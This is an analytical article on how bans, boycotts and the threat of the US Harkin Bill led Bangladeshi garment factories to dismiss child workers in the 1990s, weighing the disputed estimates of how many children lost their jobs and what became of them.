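# Unintended consequences of boycotts and bans against child labour in export industries

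## Child labour, export industries and the ways outsiders try to stop it

Governments, campaigners and shoppers use bans and boycotts to try to stop children in other countries from working in export industries. Critics argue that such pressure can leave the children worse off, because a child who loses a factory job may have no better alternative. The standard example comes from Bangladesh, where garment factories dismissed child workers in the early 1990s after an American senator, Tom Harkin, introduced the Child Labor Deterrence Act (the Harkin Bill). The bill, which never became law, would have banned imports of goods made by children under 15.

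How far the example generalises depends on how one defines child labour and how much of it goes into exports.

### What counts as child labour

Many children work without being harmed. *The State of the World's Children 1997*, the annual report of the UN children's agency UNICEF (Bellamy, 1997), describes children's work as a continuum. At one end is work that helps a child develop and leaves time for school, play and rest. At the other are prostitution, bonded labour (in which children work off a debt that their parents or grandparents ran up) and trades with well-known health risks, such as making glass bangles in Firozabad, India. Much of children's work falls somewhere in between. Bellamy gives the example of a newspaper round before school, which few people in rich countries would call exploitative even though it pays less than an adult would get.

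In 1986, UNICEF listed warning signs to help judge unclear cases of child labour. They include full-time work at too early an age, long hours, inadequate pay, too much responsibility, and work that gets in the way of education. All of these concern the job and its effect on the child, regardless of whether the product is exported.

Laws need clearer limits than a continuum provides. The two main treaties come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. The ILO's *Minimum Age Convention, 1973*, known as Convention 138, sets a general minimum age of 15, or the age at which compulsory schooling ends if that is higher. A country with a weak economy and too few schools may set the minimum at 14. For work likely to endanger health, safety or morals, the minimum is 18, though a country may lower it to 16 if the young workers have full protection and proper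 training. Countries may also allow "light work" from the age of 13 (12 where the general minimum is 14) if it is unlikely to harm the child and does not interfere with school.

Family work is harder to classify. Convention 138 allows less developed countries to initially exclude family farms and other small holdings that produce for local consumption and do not regularly hire workers. In a later survey of the convention, the ILO took a stricter view and concluded that the minimum age should also apply to unpaid work, domestic work and family farms. So a girl's work on her father's land can still count as child labour, depending on her age, her hours and how the work affects her. But a government can comply with the treaty, at least initially, even if its own law does not cover her.

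The second treaty, Convention 182, dates from June 1999, several years after the Bangladeshi dismissals. *1999 Convention Concerning the Prohibition and Immediate Action* (1999), the Centre for International Law's text of the treaty, defines a child as anyone under 18. It lists the "worst forms" of child labour as slavery and forced labour, prostitution and pornography, illicit activities such as drug trafficking, and work that is likely to harm a child's health, safety or morals. States that ratify the treaty must prohibit these as a matter of urgency and give the children they remove direct assistance and access to free basic education. The treaty also calls on member states to assist one another, but it does not make a foreign legislature or customer whose pressure led to the removal responsible for helping the children.

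To count child labourers, statisticians have to turn all this into thresholds that a household survey can record. ILO and UNICEF's *Methodology of the 2024 ILO-UNICEF Global Estimates of Child Labour* (2025) gives them by age:

- A child aged 5 to 11 is in child labour after a single hour of work a week.
- A child aged 12 to 14 is in child labour at 14 hours a week or more, or at any number of hours if the work is hazardous.
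- From 15 to 17, only hazardous work counts. This means mining, construction, a job on a list of dangerous occupations, or a week of 43 hours or more.

Under these rules, a 13-year-old who sews shirts for 48 hours a week is in child labour, but a 15-year-old who sews them for 40 hours is not, unless the occupation is on the list.

The headline figure has two gaps that matter for the Bangladeshi story. First, it excludes chores in the child's own home. Including children under 15 who do at least 21 hours of chores a week raises the rate from 7.5 to 11.8 per cent among girls aged 5 to 14, and from 8.1 to 11.1 per cent among boys. Second, hazardous work is the only one of the worst forms of child labour that ordinary household surveys can reasonably measure, and begging does not count as employment at all. A girl who left a factory to keep house, beg or sell sex could therefore drop out of the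 statistics, making child labour appear to fall.

### How many children, and how many of them in export work

On this definition, 137.6 million children were in child labour in 2024, 7.8 per cent of all children aged 5 to 17, and 54 million of them did hazardous work. ILO and UNICEF had survey data for 107 countries, home to about 60 per cent of the world's children, and estimated the rest with statistical models. The total was about 246 million in 2000, according to UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025), and nearly two thirds of children in child labour now live in sub-Saharan Africa.

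Agriculture accounts for 61 per cent of child labour, services such as domestic work and selling in markets for 27 per cent, and industry for 13 per cent (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). Industry's share rises with age, from 7 per cent among children aged 5 to 11 to 26 per cent among those aged 15 to 17. About 18 million children work in industry, but this includes mines, building sites and workshops that produce for the local market, so export factories can account for only part of the total.

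The share of child workers in export industries is hard to establish. The figure people usually quote is from Bellamy, who wrote in 1997 that it was "probably less than 5 per cent". She took this rough figure from a 1994 US Department of Labor report on manufactured and mined imports, and she admits elsewhere in her own report that nobody knew the total number of child workers. She also cites a 1995 study of cities in Bangladesh that found children in more than 300 kinds of job outside the export sector. When UNICEF launched her report, it said in the United Nations press release *UNICEF Report Demands End to Most Intolerable Forms of Child Labour* (1996) that sanctions and boycotts had raised awareness and forced some governments and business leaders to act, but that the other 95 per cent of child labourers needed different approaches.

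There is no newer global figure. The closest is a set of regional estimates for 2015 in *Ending child labour, forced labour and human trafficking in global supply chains* (ILO, OECD, IOM and UNICEF, 2019). (The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, and the IOM is the UN's migration agency.) The four agencies combined child labour surveys from 65 countries with tables that trace what each industry buys from every other industry, at home and abroad. This let them count both the child who sews a shirt for export, which they call a direct contribution, and the child who picks the cotton for it, which they call an indirect one.

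| Region | Share of child labour that contributes to exports | Direct part of that share | Direct contribution as a share of all child labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 26% | 57% | about 15% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 22% | 60% | about 13% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 12% | 62% | about 7% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 12% | 69% | about 8% |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 9% | 72% | about 6% |

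The last column multiplies the two before it. It is the closest match to UNICEF's 5 per cent, but it measures something different because direct contributions include growing crops for export and jobs in trade and transport, as well as factory work. The gap between 5 per cent and these figures is not evidence of growth over time.

For lack of better data, the ILO, OECD, IOM and UNICEF also make the strong assumption that a unit of output in a given industry uses the same amount of child labour whether the buyer is at home or abroad. Their figures are too high if export factories mostly hire adults while small workshops for the local market hire children, and too low if children cluster in export work. The agencies urge extra caution about Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, which has the highest share in the table. The estimates are therefore little more than orders of magnitude, but the old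 estimate and the new ones agree that most child labour, roughly three quarters or more in every region, serves the domestic economy.

### What each instrument acts on

Outsiders mainly use import bans, consumer boycotts and product labels against child labour. The obvious alternative is a domestic law. These four measures differ in their covered sector, the firms or activities to which a measure applies.

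Under an import ban, customs officers in the importing country turn goods away at the border, so the ban has no direct effect on farms or workshops that sell at home, or on exporters that sell to other countries. The Harkin Bill proposed such a ban. The American think tank Foreign Policy In Focus reported that the US Congress passed a narrower ban in October 1997, on imports made by forced or indentured child labour. The think tank also warned that world trade rules would presumably forbid a general ban on goods made with child labour.

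A consumer boycott affects factory workers indirectly. By refusing to buy a brand or product, shoppers can reduce a company's sales, and the company can then put pressure on its suppliers. Bellamy gives the example of the clothing chain Gap, which came under public pressure in the United States after news that girls as young as 13 were sewing its clothes in El Salvador, for up to 70 hours a week and less than $0.60 an hour. Gap agreed to insist on basic workers' rights and to let outside groups monitor its contractors. Another company might have dropped the supplier instead. A boycott also needs a brand name that shoppers recognise, so it cannot target a brick kiln or a family that employs a maid.

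A label affects prices by showing buyers which goods come from producers who accept inspection. Buyers who care can then pay more for those goods, while other producers go on selling unlabelled goods to everyone else. The best-known case is Rugmark, a scheme for hand-knotted carpets that began in India in 1994. According to Bellamy, exporters paid 0.25 per cent of the value of their carpets towards inspections, and importers paid 1 per cent towards schools and training. In the scheme's first year, inspectors found 760 children working illegally on 408 of the licensed looms, and Rugmark had withdrawn certification from 164 looms by September 1996. About a dozen inspectors had to monitor some 13,000 looms in what was largely a cottage industry. Through its effect on prices, a label can also change the wages that children earn on labelled and unlabelled looms.

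All three instruments tend to focus on the last stage of production, but children often work at earlier stages. The ILO, OECD, IOM and UNICEF estimate that only about 7 per cent of the children whose labour goes into Latin America's processed food exports work in food processing for export. Most of the others work on farms that supply it.

A domestic law against child labour covers every employer, but its effect depends on where inspectors go. Hong Kong almost eliminated child labour with a campaign that included more than 250,000 workplace inspections in 1986 alone and welfare payments to poor families, but it is a rich, compact city. Bellamy concedes that no inspectorate could cover all rural areas, or watch over children who work in their own homes or as servants in other people's. Even registered cases may lead to little punishment. An Indian campaign group, the South Asian Coalition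 on Child Servitude, complained that of 4,000 such cases some 3,500 had ended in fines of less than $6, and that no employer had gone to prison.

### The backfire argument

The case against outside pressure usually treats as one several claims about what happens after a ban, a boycott or the threat of either. The argument that such pressure backfires has four steps.

1. Pressure on an export industry leads employers to dismiss the children who work there. The prospect of a ban may be enough, without any law in force.
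2. The dismissed children do not go to school. They take other jobs, and these are more dangerous, worse paid or more degrading than the jobs they lost.
3. Their families lose a wage. Poor families send children to work in order to meet basic needs, so the loss makes them rely on child work more, and brothers and sisters may have to start work too.
4. The work moves from factories that buyers and inspectors visit to homes, small workshops, fields and streets that they do not. The harm continues, but nobody is there to see it.

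Each step can be true or false independently of the others. Factories might dismiss children who then go to school or find work no worse than sewing. A family that loses a wage might cut its spending rather than send another child to work. Hidden work may be safer or more dangerous than the factory job it replaced, so the fourth step needs evidence about working conditions as well as location.

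## An unpassed American bill and the dismissals in Bangladesh, 1992–1995

In the first step of the backfire argument, employers may dismiss children because of a ban that does not yet exist. This is a threat effect, a change in behaviour that comes from the prospect of a rule or boycott that is not in force. The Harkin Bill is the usual example, because Congress never passed it and Bangladeshi garment factories dismissed children anyway. The evidence on how many children lost their jobs, and how far the bill was the reason, is less certain than most retellings suggest.

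### What the bill would have done

Harkin introduced the bill in 1992, 1993, 1995, 1997 and 1999. The version that caused the most alarm in Bangladesh was S. 613, introduced on 18 March 1993. The official record of the U.S. Congress's *Child Labor Deterrence Act of 1993* (1993) lists nine co-sponsors and a referral to the Senate Finance Committee, where the bill remained a year later.

Kelleher (1994) explains in *The Child Labor Deterrence Act* that the ban would have worked industry by industry. The US Secretary of Labor would review the evidence and identify foreign industries that used children under 15 to make goods for the American market. Anyone could petition for an investigation, and the Secretary would have 90 days to decide whether to take it further. Before identifying an industry, the Secretary would have to consult four other senior officials and consider public comments. Customs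 would then turn away all manufactured goods from that industry, except those already in transit or adequately certified as made without child labour.

Under the bill, anyone who brought banned goods into the United States would have faced a civil penalty of up to $25,000 and, if they had acted intentionally, a fine of $10,000 to $35,000, a year in prison, or both. A factory owner in Dhaka, the Bangladeshi capital, would not have been fined but risked losing his customers.

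Kelleher notes that the bill did not cover farming or, in most cases, unpaid work for a child's own family, although most working children in many developing countries do one or the other. Bhattacharya (1996) estimates in *International Trade, Social Labelling and Developing Countries* that about 15 million Bangladeshi children aged 5 to 14 were working, more than 82 per cent of them in agriculture. If 50,000 worked in garment factories, they were about a third of one per cent of the country's working children.

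The 1993 text also gave critics a reason to doubt the motives behind the bill, because it stated that imports made by children should not put adult jobs at risk in the United States and other developed countries. The version in the Congressional Record (1997) drops that statement and refers instead to the millions of adults who go without work because employers hire children. It would have authorised $10 million a year for five years for the ILO's programme against child labour, and it applied only to industries that broke their own country's child labour laws. Harkin still told the Senate that manufacturers who exploited child labour were "forewarned".

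An exporter with good legal advice had some reason to think that the ban would never take effect. Kelleher concluded that the bill would violate the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed world trade. In 1991 a GATT panel had ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna, imposed because the fishing methods killed dolphins. The panel held that a country could not keep out a product because of how foreigners produced it if the product itself was no different, and a shirt sewn by a child is no different from one sewn by an adult.

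### Why Bangladesh was exposed

Few countries had as much to lose from the bill as Bangladesh. Bhattacharya reports that its garment exports grew from about $31 million in 1983–84, less than 4 per cent of all exports, to about $1.6 billion in 1994–95, or 63 per cent. The United States bought about 52 per cent of these garments by value. UNICEF puts the American share at 60 per cent in 1994, worth some $900 million. On either figure, garment sales to the United States brought in about a third of Bangladesh's export earnings. The factories exported nearly everything they made, so they could not fall back on customers at home.

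The Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), the industry's central employers' body, could also put pressure on individual factories. It administered the import quotas that applied to almost all the garments Bangladesh sold to the United States, so a factory that fell out with it risked losing access to the American market.

Some owners later thought they should have called the Americans' bluff. In *Thank You Mr. Harkin, Sir!*, Shahidul Alam's report from the factories and the schools for dismissed children, one owner says that without Bangladesh's 150 million shirts a year, a $12 shirt at the American chain Kmart would have cost $24. The figures in Bhattacharya's article do not support this. Garment workers cost $0.20 an hour in Bangladesh and $0.40 in Pakistan, Vietnam and Indonesia, but labour made up only about 12 per cent of the cost of a garment. If workers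 there were equally productive, moving an order to Pakistan would have added roughly 12 per cent to the cost of making the shirt. The Asian-American Free Labor Institute (AAFLI), set up by the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, expected buyers who left Bangladesh to go to India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka or Vietnam.

### From the warning letter to the agreement

The BGMEA wrote to its members in November 1992 to warn them about employing children. On 22 December the American television network NBC broadcast a report showing children in Bangladesh making clothes for Wal-Mart, the largest American retailer. Nine days later several Dhaka newspapers covered the subject. *The Telegraph* reported that the BGMEA had warned members of "dire consequences", and the *Daily Star* reported in a headline that 50,000 child workers might lose their jobs. The first dismissals came that winter, before Harkin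 reintroduced his bill in March 1993.

The bill's reintroduction turned a concern within the industry into a national debate. In May UNICEF's representative in Bangladesh, Rolf Carriere, publicly opposed abolishing child labour quickly. In August several Bangladeshi labour and rights groups issued a joint statement on the bill. Bhattacharya writes that such groups did not deny that children worked in the factories, but saw the campaign as a conspiracy by protectionist lobbies. In September the BGMEA announced that it would work with the ILO, UNICEF and the government to set up schools for child workers.

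The largest wave of dismissals came that autumn, according to *By the Sweat and Toil of Children* (1994), a U.S. Department of Labor report to Congress. Employers feared that the bill was about to pass and dismissed an estimated 50,000 children, about three quarters of those in the industry. International organisations and charities then pressed the factories to keep the remaining children until there was an alternative for them.

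In April 1994 the BGMEA declared that there was no child labour in its factories. In May its president told an American official that 8,000 to 10,000 children worked in them. On 4 July it promised to remove all the children by 31 October, and on the same day it opened one small school and clinic in Dhaka. The ILO, UNICEF and local charities feared for the children who would lose their jobs, and the BGMEA put off the removal.

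Talks with American officials over the following winter produced a draft agreement, which AAFLI and UNICEF were also to sign. The BGMEA's executive committee accepted it, but members rejected it at an extraordinary general meeting on 17 May 1995, with 311 of 352 against. Bhattacharya says they objected mainly to letting charities inspect their factories.

AAFLI responded that it would go ahead with a consumer boycott together with the Child Labor Coalition, an American alliance of 40 organisations that had threatened to start one in July. The BGMEA soon returned to the talks, though it now preferred to deal with the ILO and UNICEF. By 29 May the parties had agreed to look for a solution in a revised text. The BGMEA's executive committee approved a new draft on 20 June, and the government accepted it with minor changes two days later. On 4 July 1995 the BGMEA, UNICEF and the ILO signed a memorandum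 of understanding (the 1995 agreement) to move children under 14 from the factories into schools.

### Why dismissal was the cheapest response

Children did the jobs that were easiest to fill. A 1991 survey cited by Bhattacharya found that 66 per cent of child workers were sewing helpers and 15 per cent were finishing helpers. The Department of Labor describes children trimming loose threads, carrying garments between work stations and packing the finished clothes. Adults normally did the cutting and machine sewing, so a factory that dismissed its children lost very little skill.

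The industry lost cheap labour when it dismissed the children. AAFLI found in a study of 143 factories that workers in junior jobs earned 300 to 500 taka a month, or about $8 to $13. Alam reports that children worked for 500 taka when the legal minimum for a helper was 930, so an adult on the legal wage cost about $10 a month more. AAFLI's figures for typical earnings, $22.50 for an adult and $12.50 for a child, give the same gap.

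By a rough calculation, replacing 50,000 children at an extra $10 a month each would have cost the industry only about $6 million a year. The United States bought nearly $750 million of Bangladeshi clothing in 1993. About 83 per cent of the cost of making a garment went on materials, mostly imported fabric, so perhaps $125 million of those sales stayed in Bangladesh. On these figures, replacing the children made sense for the industry and its adult workers together if the chance of losing the American market was at least 5 per cent a year. Owners received only part of the $125 million as profit, so their own break-even point was higher, but they did not need to believe that the bill would probably pass.

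Because the US government would have listed whole industries under the ban, child labour in one factory also put every other factory's exports at risk. The 1991 survey found child workers concentrated in about a fifth of the sector. Most BGMEA members therefore had little or nothing to lose by removing children, but they might lose their American orders if other firms kept employing them. The exception for certified goods would have helped a careful exporter only if someone trustworthy could inspect his factory, and the members balked at outside inspectors in May 1995.

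Employers in Bangladesh also faced no penalty for dismissing the children, who had no union and no grievance procedure. The Factories Act of 1965 already prohibited factory work below the age of 14, with a maximum fine of 1,000 taka (about $25), but the Labour Ministry could not give the visiting American official any information on inspections or prosecutions. An employer who dismissed a 12-year-old was therefore belatedly obeying the law, whereas keeping her on shorter hours or paying for her schooling would have meant admitting that he had been breaking it.

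Managers had other reasons to prefer children. One told Alam that ten- to twelve-year-olds were the best workers because they were obedient and easy to control. Another said he sometimes took the risk of employing a child who was very badly off. Bangladesh did not register births, so factories judged age by size. Children told Alam they had lost their jobs because they "didn't make the size". A malnourished girl of 13 had to leave even though a taller girl of the same age could stay.

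### How many children lost their jobs

Nearly everyone repeats the number 50,000. Alam takes it from an October 1994 press release in which the garment employers blamed the job losses on the Harkin Bill. But it had already appeared in the *Daily Star* headline of December 1992, as the number of children who might lose their jobs. In May 1993 Carriere used it for the number of children working in the industry. The Department of Labor used it in July 1994 for dismissals in the autumn of 1993, without naming a source, and *Mother Jones* (1999) dated the same 50,000 dismissals to 1992.

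No one seems to have counted the children as they left. The best substitute is an estimate of how many were employed beforehand, but these estimates differ by a factor of more than ten. The table below shows those collected by the Department of Labor. The highest comes from the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions (ICFTU), which was campaigning against child labour at the time. Where a source gave only a percentage, the table applies it to a workforce of 700,000.

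| Who gave the estimate | When | Children in garment factories |
|---|---|---|
| *Daily Star* | January 1993 | 55,000 |
| UNICEF's representative | May 1993 | 50,000 |
| President of the BGMEA | May 1994 | 8,000–10,000 |
| Bangladesh's Joint Secretary for Export | May 1994 | 2–3% of workers (14,000–21,000) |
| ICFTU | June 1994 | 20–40% of workers (140,000–280,000) |
| AAFLI | 1994 | 25,000–30,000 |
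| US officials, from factory visits | 1994 | 5–20% of workers (35,000–140,000) |

Claims that the industry employed 250,000 children fall near the top of the ICFTU's range. More cautious estimates run from 50,000 to 100,000.

Part of the disagreement is about the size of the industry. The 1991 survey found that 13.2 per cent of garment workers were aged 10 to 14, the only figure here from a representative sample. But by official figures the industry had about 290,000 workers in 1993, while the BGMEA claimed 700,000 to 800,000. Applying 13.2 per cent to these totals gives from 38,000 to 106,000 children. Many children also lied about their age for fear of dismissal, and the small workshops that took subcontracted orders often escaped notice.

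The people who gave the figures had a stake in them. The BGMEA had strong reason to tell buyers and American officials that the industry employed few children, and it did so. When it wanted to show the bill's effects, it benefited from reporting many dismissals, which made the industry look both compliant and wronged. Campaigners for a ban benefited from a high count of working children, but AAFLI gave one of the lower estimates while it was pressing for action, which makes its figure more credible than most.

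The survey under the 1995 agreement was the first attempt at a full count. It initially found 12,305 under-age workers, according to Bhattacharya, while Alam gives 10,547 as the number registered. Neither figure shows how many children the factories had once employed. Alam writes that few owners admitted to employing children and that many children had lost their jobs before registration began. The BGMEA had also agreed to pay half the cost of the children's school stipends, so each child registered added to its expenses.

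Bhattacharya offers another explanation for the low count, that employers sacked more than 40,000 children immediately after the signing. He gives no source for this, and the number is close to the difference between his own estimate of 50,000 to 55,000 children working in the industry in 1994–95 and the survey's 12,305. He reached that estimate by applying the 1991 percentage to the larger workforce of 1995, without accounting for the dismissals of 1993. He and the Department of Labor can both be right only if the factories took on tens of thousands of children between those dismissals and the signing.

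The Department of Labor's version is at least consistent with other figures. If 50,000 children were three quarters of the total, there were about 67,000 before the autumn of 1993 and 17,000 after it. The figure of 17,000 lies between the BGMEA's and AAFLI's estimates for 1994 and is not far from a count of about 12,000 a year later. But these estimates are weak, and they may count some children twice, since observers believed that many had moved to other garment factories, where they could lose a second job. It is reasonable to say that tens of thousands of children were out of their jobs by 1995, though the precise figure of 50,000 is not based on a count.

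### Was it the bill?

The Department of Labor and UNICEF both name the bill as the cause of the dismissals, and UNICEF says the "mere threat" of it panicked the industry. The timing makes the bill's role less clear. The BGMEA sent its letter after Harkin had introduced his bill but a month before the NBC broadcast, so the broadcast cannot explain the letter. But the first dismissals followed both the bill and the broadcast, and they came before March 1993, when by Bhattacharya's account the bill set off the public debate. Foreign reporters had also found the factories by then. In July 1992 the *Toronto Star* described children working in oppressive heat and thick cotton dust, with three-minute toilet breaks.

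The bill alone gave owners little reason to dismiss children quickly. Even after Congress passed it, the Secretary of Labor would have needed time to review the evidence, consult colleagues and hear the public before listing an industry. Owners could have waited until the bill passed to dismiss the children. But a retailer can cancel an order the day after a television report. Either the owners badly misjudged how close the bill was to becoming law, or much of their fear was about how buyers would react.

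The events of 1995 suggest that buyers influenced factory owners more than the bill did. Harkin reintroduced the bill on 6 April, and six weeks later the BGMEA's members voted down the draft agreement by a huge majority. The BGMEA resumed negotiations within twelve days of the call for a boycott. Meanwhile, Wal-Mart and Kmart were pressing their suppliers for labels certifying that clothes were free of child labour. Bhattacharya judges that the prospect of a law helped to trigger the crisis, but that American campaign groups did most to bring it to a head. The effect of the boycott call is hard to isolate, because the US Embassy also took part in the talks and the new text dropped the inspections by charities that members had disliked. Still, the influence of buyers fits the account of Saleha, an under-age worker who had never heard of Senator Harkin but told Alam that managers hid her under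 tables, in the toilet or on the roof whenever foreign buyers came to the factory.

These pressures also strengthened one another. The Senate bill gave campaigners and television producers a story, and worried retailers made the bill look more likely to pass. Because this was a single episode in one country, nobody can work out what share of the dismissals each pressure caused. Events in the winter of 1992–93 suggest that some would have happened without the bill. If so, the case shows a threat effect of American pressure in general, which a campaign group or a nervous retailer could produce without a bill.

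## What became of the dismissed children

The second step of the backfire argument is about displacement, a dismissed worker's move to another activity, whether better or worse, such as from a sewing floor to a classroom or a brickyard. Dismissal harmed a child if her life afterwards was worse than it would have been if she had not been dismissed. Her situation the day before the dismissal is a poor guide to what that life would have been, because children also left garment jobs for other reasons, and those who stayed could move up.

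Suppose that 10 of every 100 dismissed children are in more dangerous work two years later. If 4 of every 100 children who kept their jobs also moved to such work in that time, the dismissals account for only 6 of the 10. Comparing the two groups can also increase the estimated harm, because a child dismissed at 11 lost a helper's wage at once and perhaps an operator's wage later. A senior ILO official told Alam that in three years a helper could have become a machine operator, with better pay and more savings. Alam met a girl named Sabeena who was operating a machine at 13, after about 18 months in the industry. With overtime, she took home 2,200 taka a month (about $52), more than four times a child helper's usual wage.

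### The study behind UNICEF's account

Most accounts of what happened to the dismissed children go back to two passages in UNICEF's 1997 report. In the main text, Bellamy writes that a study "sponsored by international organizations" traced some of the children and found that some of these were in more hazardous situations, in unsafe workshops that paid them less, or in prostitution. In a panel on Bangladesh, she describes a series of follow-up visits by UNICEF, the ILO and local charities, and writes that the children had looked for other ways to earn money and ended up crushing stones, hustling on the street or selling sex, all of which she considers more dangerous and exploitative than making clothes.

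The two passages may or may not describe the same research. Bellamy does not say in either passage how many children the researchers looked for, how they chose them, how many they found, or what share were in school, at work or looking for work. She gives an endnote for Bangladesh's garment exports but none for the tracing study.

The original study has not been found. The notes to *Western Policies on Child Labor Abroad* (2006), an article in a journal of ethics and international affairs, cite White (1996), *Globalization and the child labor problem*. White based his discussion of the Bangladeshi case on Boyden and Myers (1995), *Exploring Alternative Approaches to Combating Child Labour*, a set of case studies that UNICEF published. Those case studies are the best place to start looking for the missing figures.

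The 2006 article also notes, citing *Child labor in Bangladesh* (Rahman, Khanam and Absar, 1999) and a master's dissertation by Runa Begum, that the children dismissed before the 1995 agreement were very difficult to trace. The researchers' sample is therefore unlikely to have been representative, whatever its size.

UNICEF and the ILO also had a stake in the result, because evidence that sudden dismissal hurt children supported the gradual approach that UNICEF's representative had already favoured and that both agencies then negotiated. This calls for a degree of caution, although the word "some" in the description of the harm makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely.

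### How "some" became "most"

The panel in UNICEF's own report was the first to overstate the finding, by omitting the word "some". Alam omitted it too, writing that UNICEF and the ILO had found the displaced children in stone-crushing and street hustling, though he left out prostitution. In 1999 *Mother Jones* reported that factories had fired about 50,000 children and that UNICEF researchers had found "the children" in other, often more dangerous jobs, including prostitution. Readers would assume from those two statements that the researchers had found all 50,000.

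Popular accounts have since credited UNICEF with finding that most of the children ended up in much worse situations, and that many of the girls became prostitutes. Specialists have been more careful. *A place for work in children's lives?* (Bourdillon, Levison and colleagues, 2009) says that follow-up studies in Morocco and Bangladesh showed harm to many children and their families, though Bellamy's main text does not support even the word "many".

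The choice of word matters because "some" could mean almost any share. If 50,000 children lost their jobs and 5 per cent of them went into more dangerous work, that would be 2,500 children, whereas 60 per cent would be 30,000. The lower figure would be a serious failure, though the policy might still have helped most of the children. The higher figure would mean that the policy harmed most of them.

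The claim about prostitution is the most serious and has the least evidence. A handful of cases would make Bellamy's sentence true, but she gives no number, age or individual story. Neither Alam nor the garment union that later described where the children went mentions prostitution.

### Where individual children went

Journalists' interviews give the names and ages of some dismissed children but don't show what proportion met each outcome. Alam found that boys who had left the garment factories got jobs in welding shops and bicycle factories, while girls usually stayed at home to do housework and look after smaller children. Many girls married to ease their families' money problems. Moyna, a ten-year-old orphan, had supported herself and her grandmother on her wages, and after she lost her job they both depended on relatives.

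Bellamy writes that most of the dismissed children were girls. If Alam is right about what girls usually did, the most common outcome may have been unpaid work at home, which the retellings hardly mention. This may have been a relief from long hours for some girls, but for others it meant losing their only income and marrying early.

The British magazine *New Statesman* published a longer list of destinations from Jehanara Begum, an organiser with the Union of Garment Workers. She said that children fell into casual work with no adult supervision. Many became brick-breakers, and others went to small repair shops and garages or to factories that made fireworks, balloons or glass. Some sold flowers and trinkets in the street. She also said that the average age of domestic workers fell, which suggests that younger children were entering service. Her account was not based on a survey, and she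 would have been less likely to hear about children who returned to a village or settled into school.

In one of the magazine's own cases, a child went directly from dismissal to a new job. Arif was ten when he went to live in the factory where his sister was a machinist. He cut threads and sewed buttonholes during the day and slept on bundles of cloth at night, when he and the other children also served as unofficial watchmen. When the children had to go, the owner told them to leave the same day. He gave Arif 200 taka, about $4, and the next day Arif was selling flowers at the traffic lights.

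Other children did go to school. Bellamy briefly profiles Rakib, also ten, who had lost his garment job because he was under age and was now in school. He hoped that studying would get him a good job so that he could help his mother. His story comes from case studies that P. Pelto prepared for UNICEF Bangladesh. Another boy, Shahjahan, attended one of the special schools set up under the 1995 agreement and also worked nine and a half hours a day in a tailoring shop. A researcher who recorded only one activity for each child would miss either his schooling or his job.

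According to Bellamy, several mothers of dismissed children had to give up their own jobs to look after them, so these families could lose two wages. A study of only the children's work would miss the mother's lost wage. Such losses support the argument Bissell makes in *Youth Garment Workers in Bangladesh*, after two years of research in Dhaka, that efforts to end child labour must take account of the rights of women as well as children, or they may violate the rights of both.

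### Garment work compared with the alternatives

Whether the new jobs were worse depends partly on how bad the old ones were. Sabeena worked seven days a week and left home at seven in the morning. She studied from about eleven at night, usually by candlelight, with a tutor she paid. Moyna remembered crying when managers forced her to work overtime on Thursday nights, because *Arabian Nights* was on television then.

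The table compares garment work with other jobs that children did in Bangladesh in the same period or soon afterwards. None of the children in the other jobs is known to have worked in a garment factory, so the table does not track the same children before and after dismissal.

| Work | Child | Pay | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garment helper | Shilpi, 14 | 400 taka a month | Folded finished shirts | Bellamy |
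| Garment machine operator | Sabeena, 13 | 2,200 taka a month with overtime | Seven days a week | Alam |
| Brick-breaking | Amina, 10 | Not known; her mother kept track of it | Gashes and blows to the hands | Bellamy |
| Waste-picking | Shujon, 8, and his brother | 5–10 taka a bagful | Left several hours a day for a free school | Bellamy |
| Domestic service | Julekha, 13 | Not given | Locked in when the family went out; had never been to school | Bellamy |
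| Domestic service | Shamina, about 9 | No wage | Still serving guests at 10.30 p.m. | New Statesman |
| Welding | Roubel, 13 | 500 taka a month, after two years unpaid | Burned hands; a strip of plastic to shield his eyes | New Statesman |

Shujon and his brother would have had to sell between 40 and 80 bags of waste a month to match Shilpi's wage. Roubel earned slightly more than Shilpi, but only after two years without pay. Domestic service seems to have paid worst, at least in cash. Shujon's mother earned 100 taka a month as a servant, a quarter of what Shilpi got for folding shirts, although servants often received food and lodging as well.

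Brick-breaking and welding also look more dangerous than trimming threads or folding shirts. The factories had no clear advantage in working hours, and waste-picking left Shujon more time for school than Sabeena had. A reporter or researcher chose these few cases to illustrate a point, so they show what such jobs could be like but are weak evidence about averages.

The choices families made when they had alternatives are better evidence. Alam reports that middle-class households complained of a shortage of servants, because working-class women and children preferred to work in garment factories. He attributes this preference to self-respect as well as pay. Children also told him that earning money gave them a status other children lacked.

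The economists Christiaan Grootaert and Ravi Kanbur, whom Bhattacharya quotes, argue more generally that where children work because their families are poor, a ban leaves the family worse off by removing one of its options. They add that a child whose treatment at home depends on her earnings may also lose influence over how the family shares what it has. On this view, a family that had chosen the factory over domestic service must be worse off when the factory dismisses the child.

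The argument is sound within limits, but it does not measure how much the family loses. A boy who was almost as willing to work in a bicycle workshop loses little by moving there. Parents may also misjudge the dangers of a job, or put the household's need for money ahead of the child's interests. And families were choosing among the options open to them at the time, so a child who preferred a factory to domestic service might still have preferred school to both. Pelto found in interviews that the large majority of working children in Bangladesh wanted to go to school. Amina wished there were some way to pay even the small costs of attending, and Taslima, a garment worker of 13, said she could study in the mornings and work in the afternoons if someone paid her school expenses.

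Child labour totals would largely not reflect these differences, because a 12-year-old who works full time counts as one child labourer whether she folds shirts or breaks bricks.

### Dismissals in Morocco and Pakistan

The second documented case comes from Meknes, Morocco, where a garment factory reportedly dismissed a number of young girl apprentices without warning between November 1995 and February 1996. At the time, *World in Action*, a programme from the British company Granada Television, was investigating the ethical conduct of the retailer Marks & Spencer. Defence for Children International and the International Society for the Prevention of Child Abuse and Neglect had set up an International Working Group on Child Labour, which decided to find out how the dismissals had affected the girls and their families.

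*Forgotten on the Pyama Trail*, the resulting study by Zalami, Reddy and colleagues, draws on interviews and discussions with a sample of the girls. It concludes that working children need "more gentle and comprehensive solutions". No import ban was involved, so the case supports the view that publicity about a foreign buyer can be enough to make children lose their jobs. But nobody established how many girls the factory dismissed, and the link to the television investigation is inferred from timing. The interviews can show how losing a job affected particular girls, but not what share of the dismissed girls suffered.

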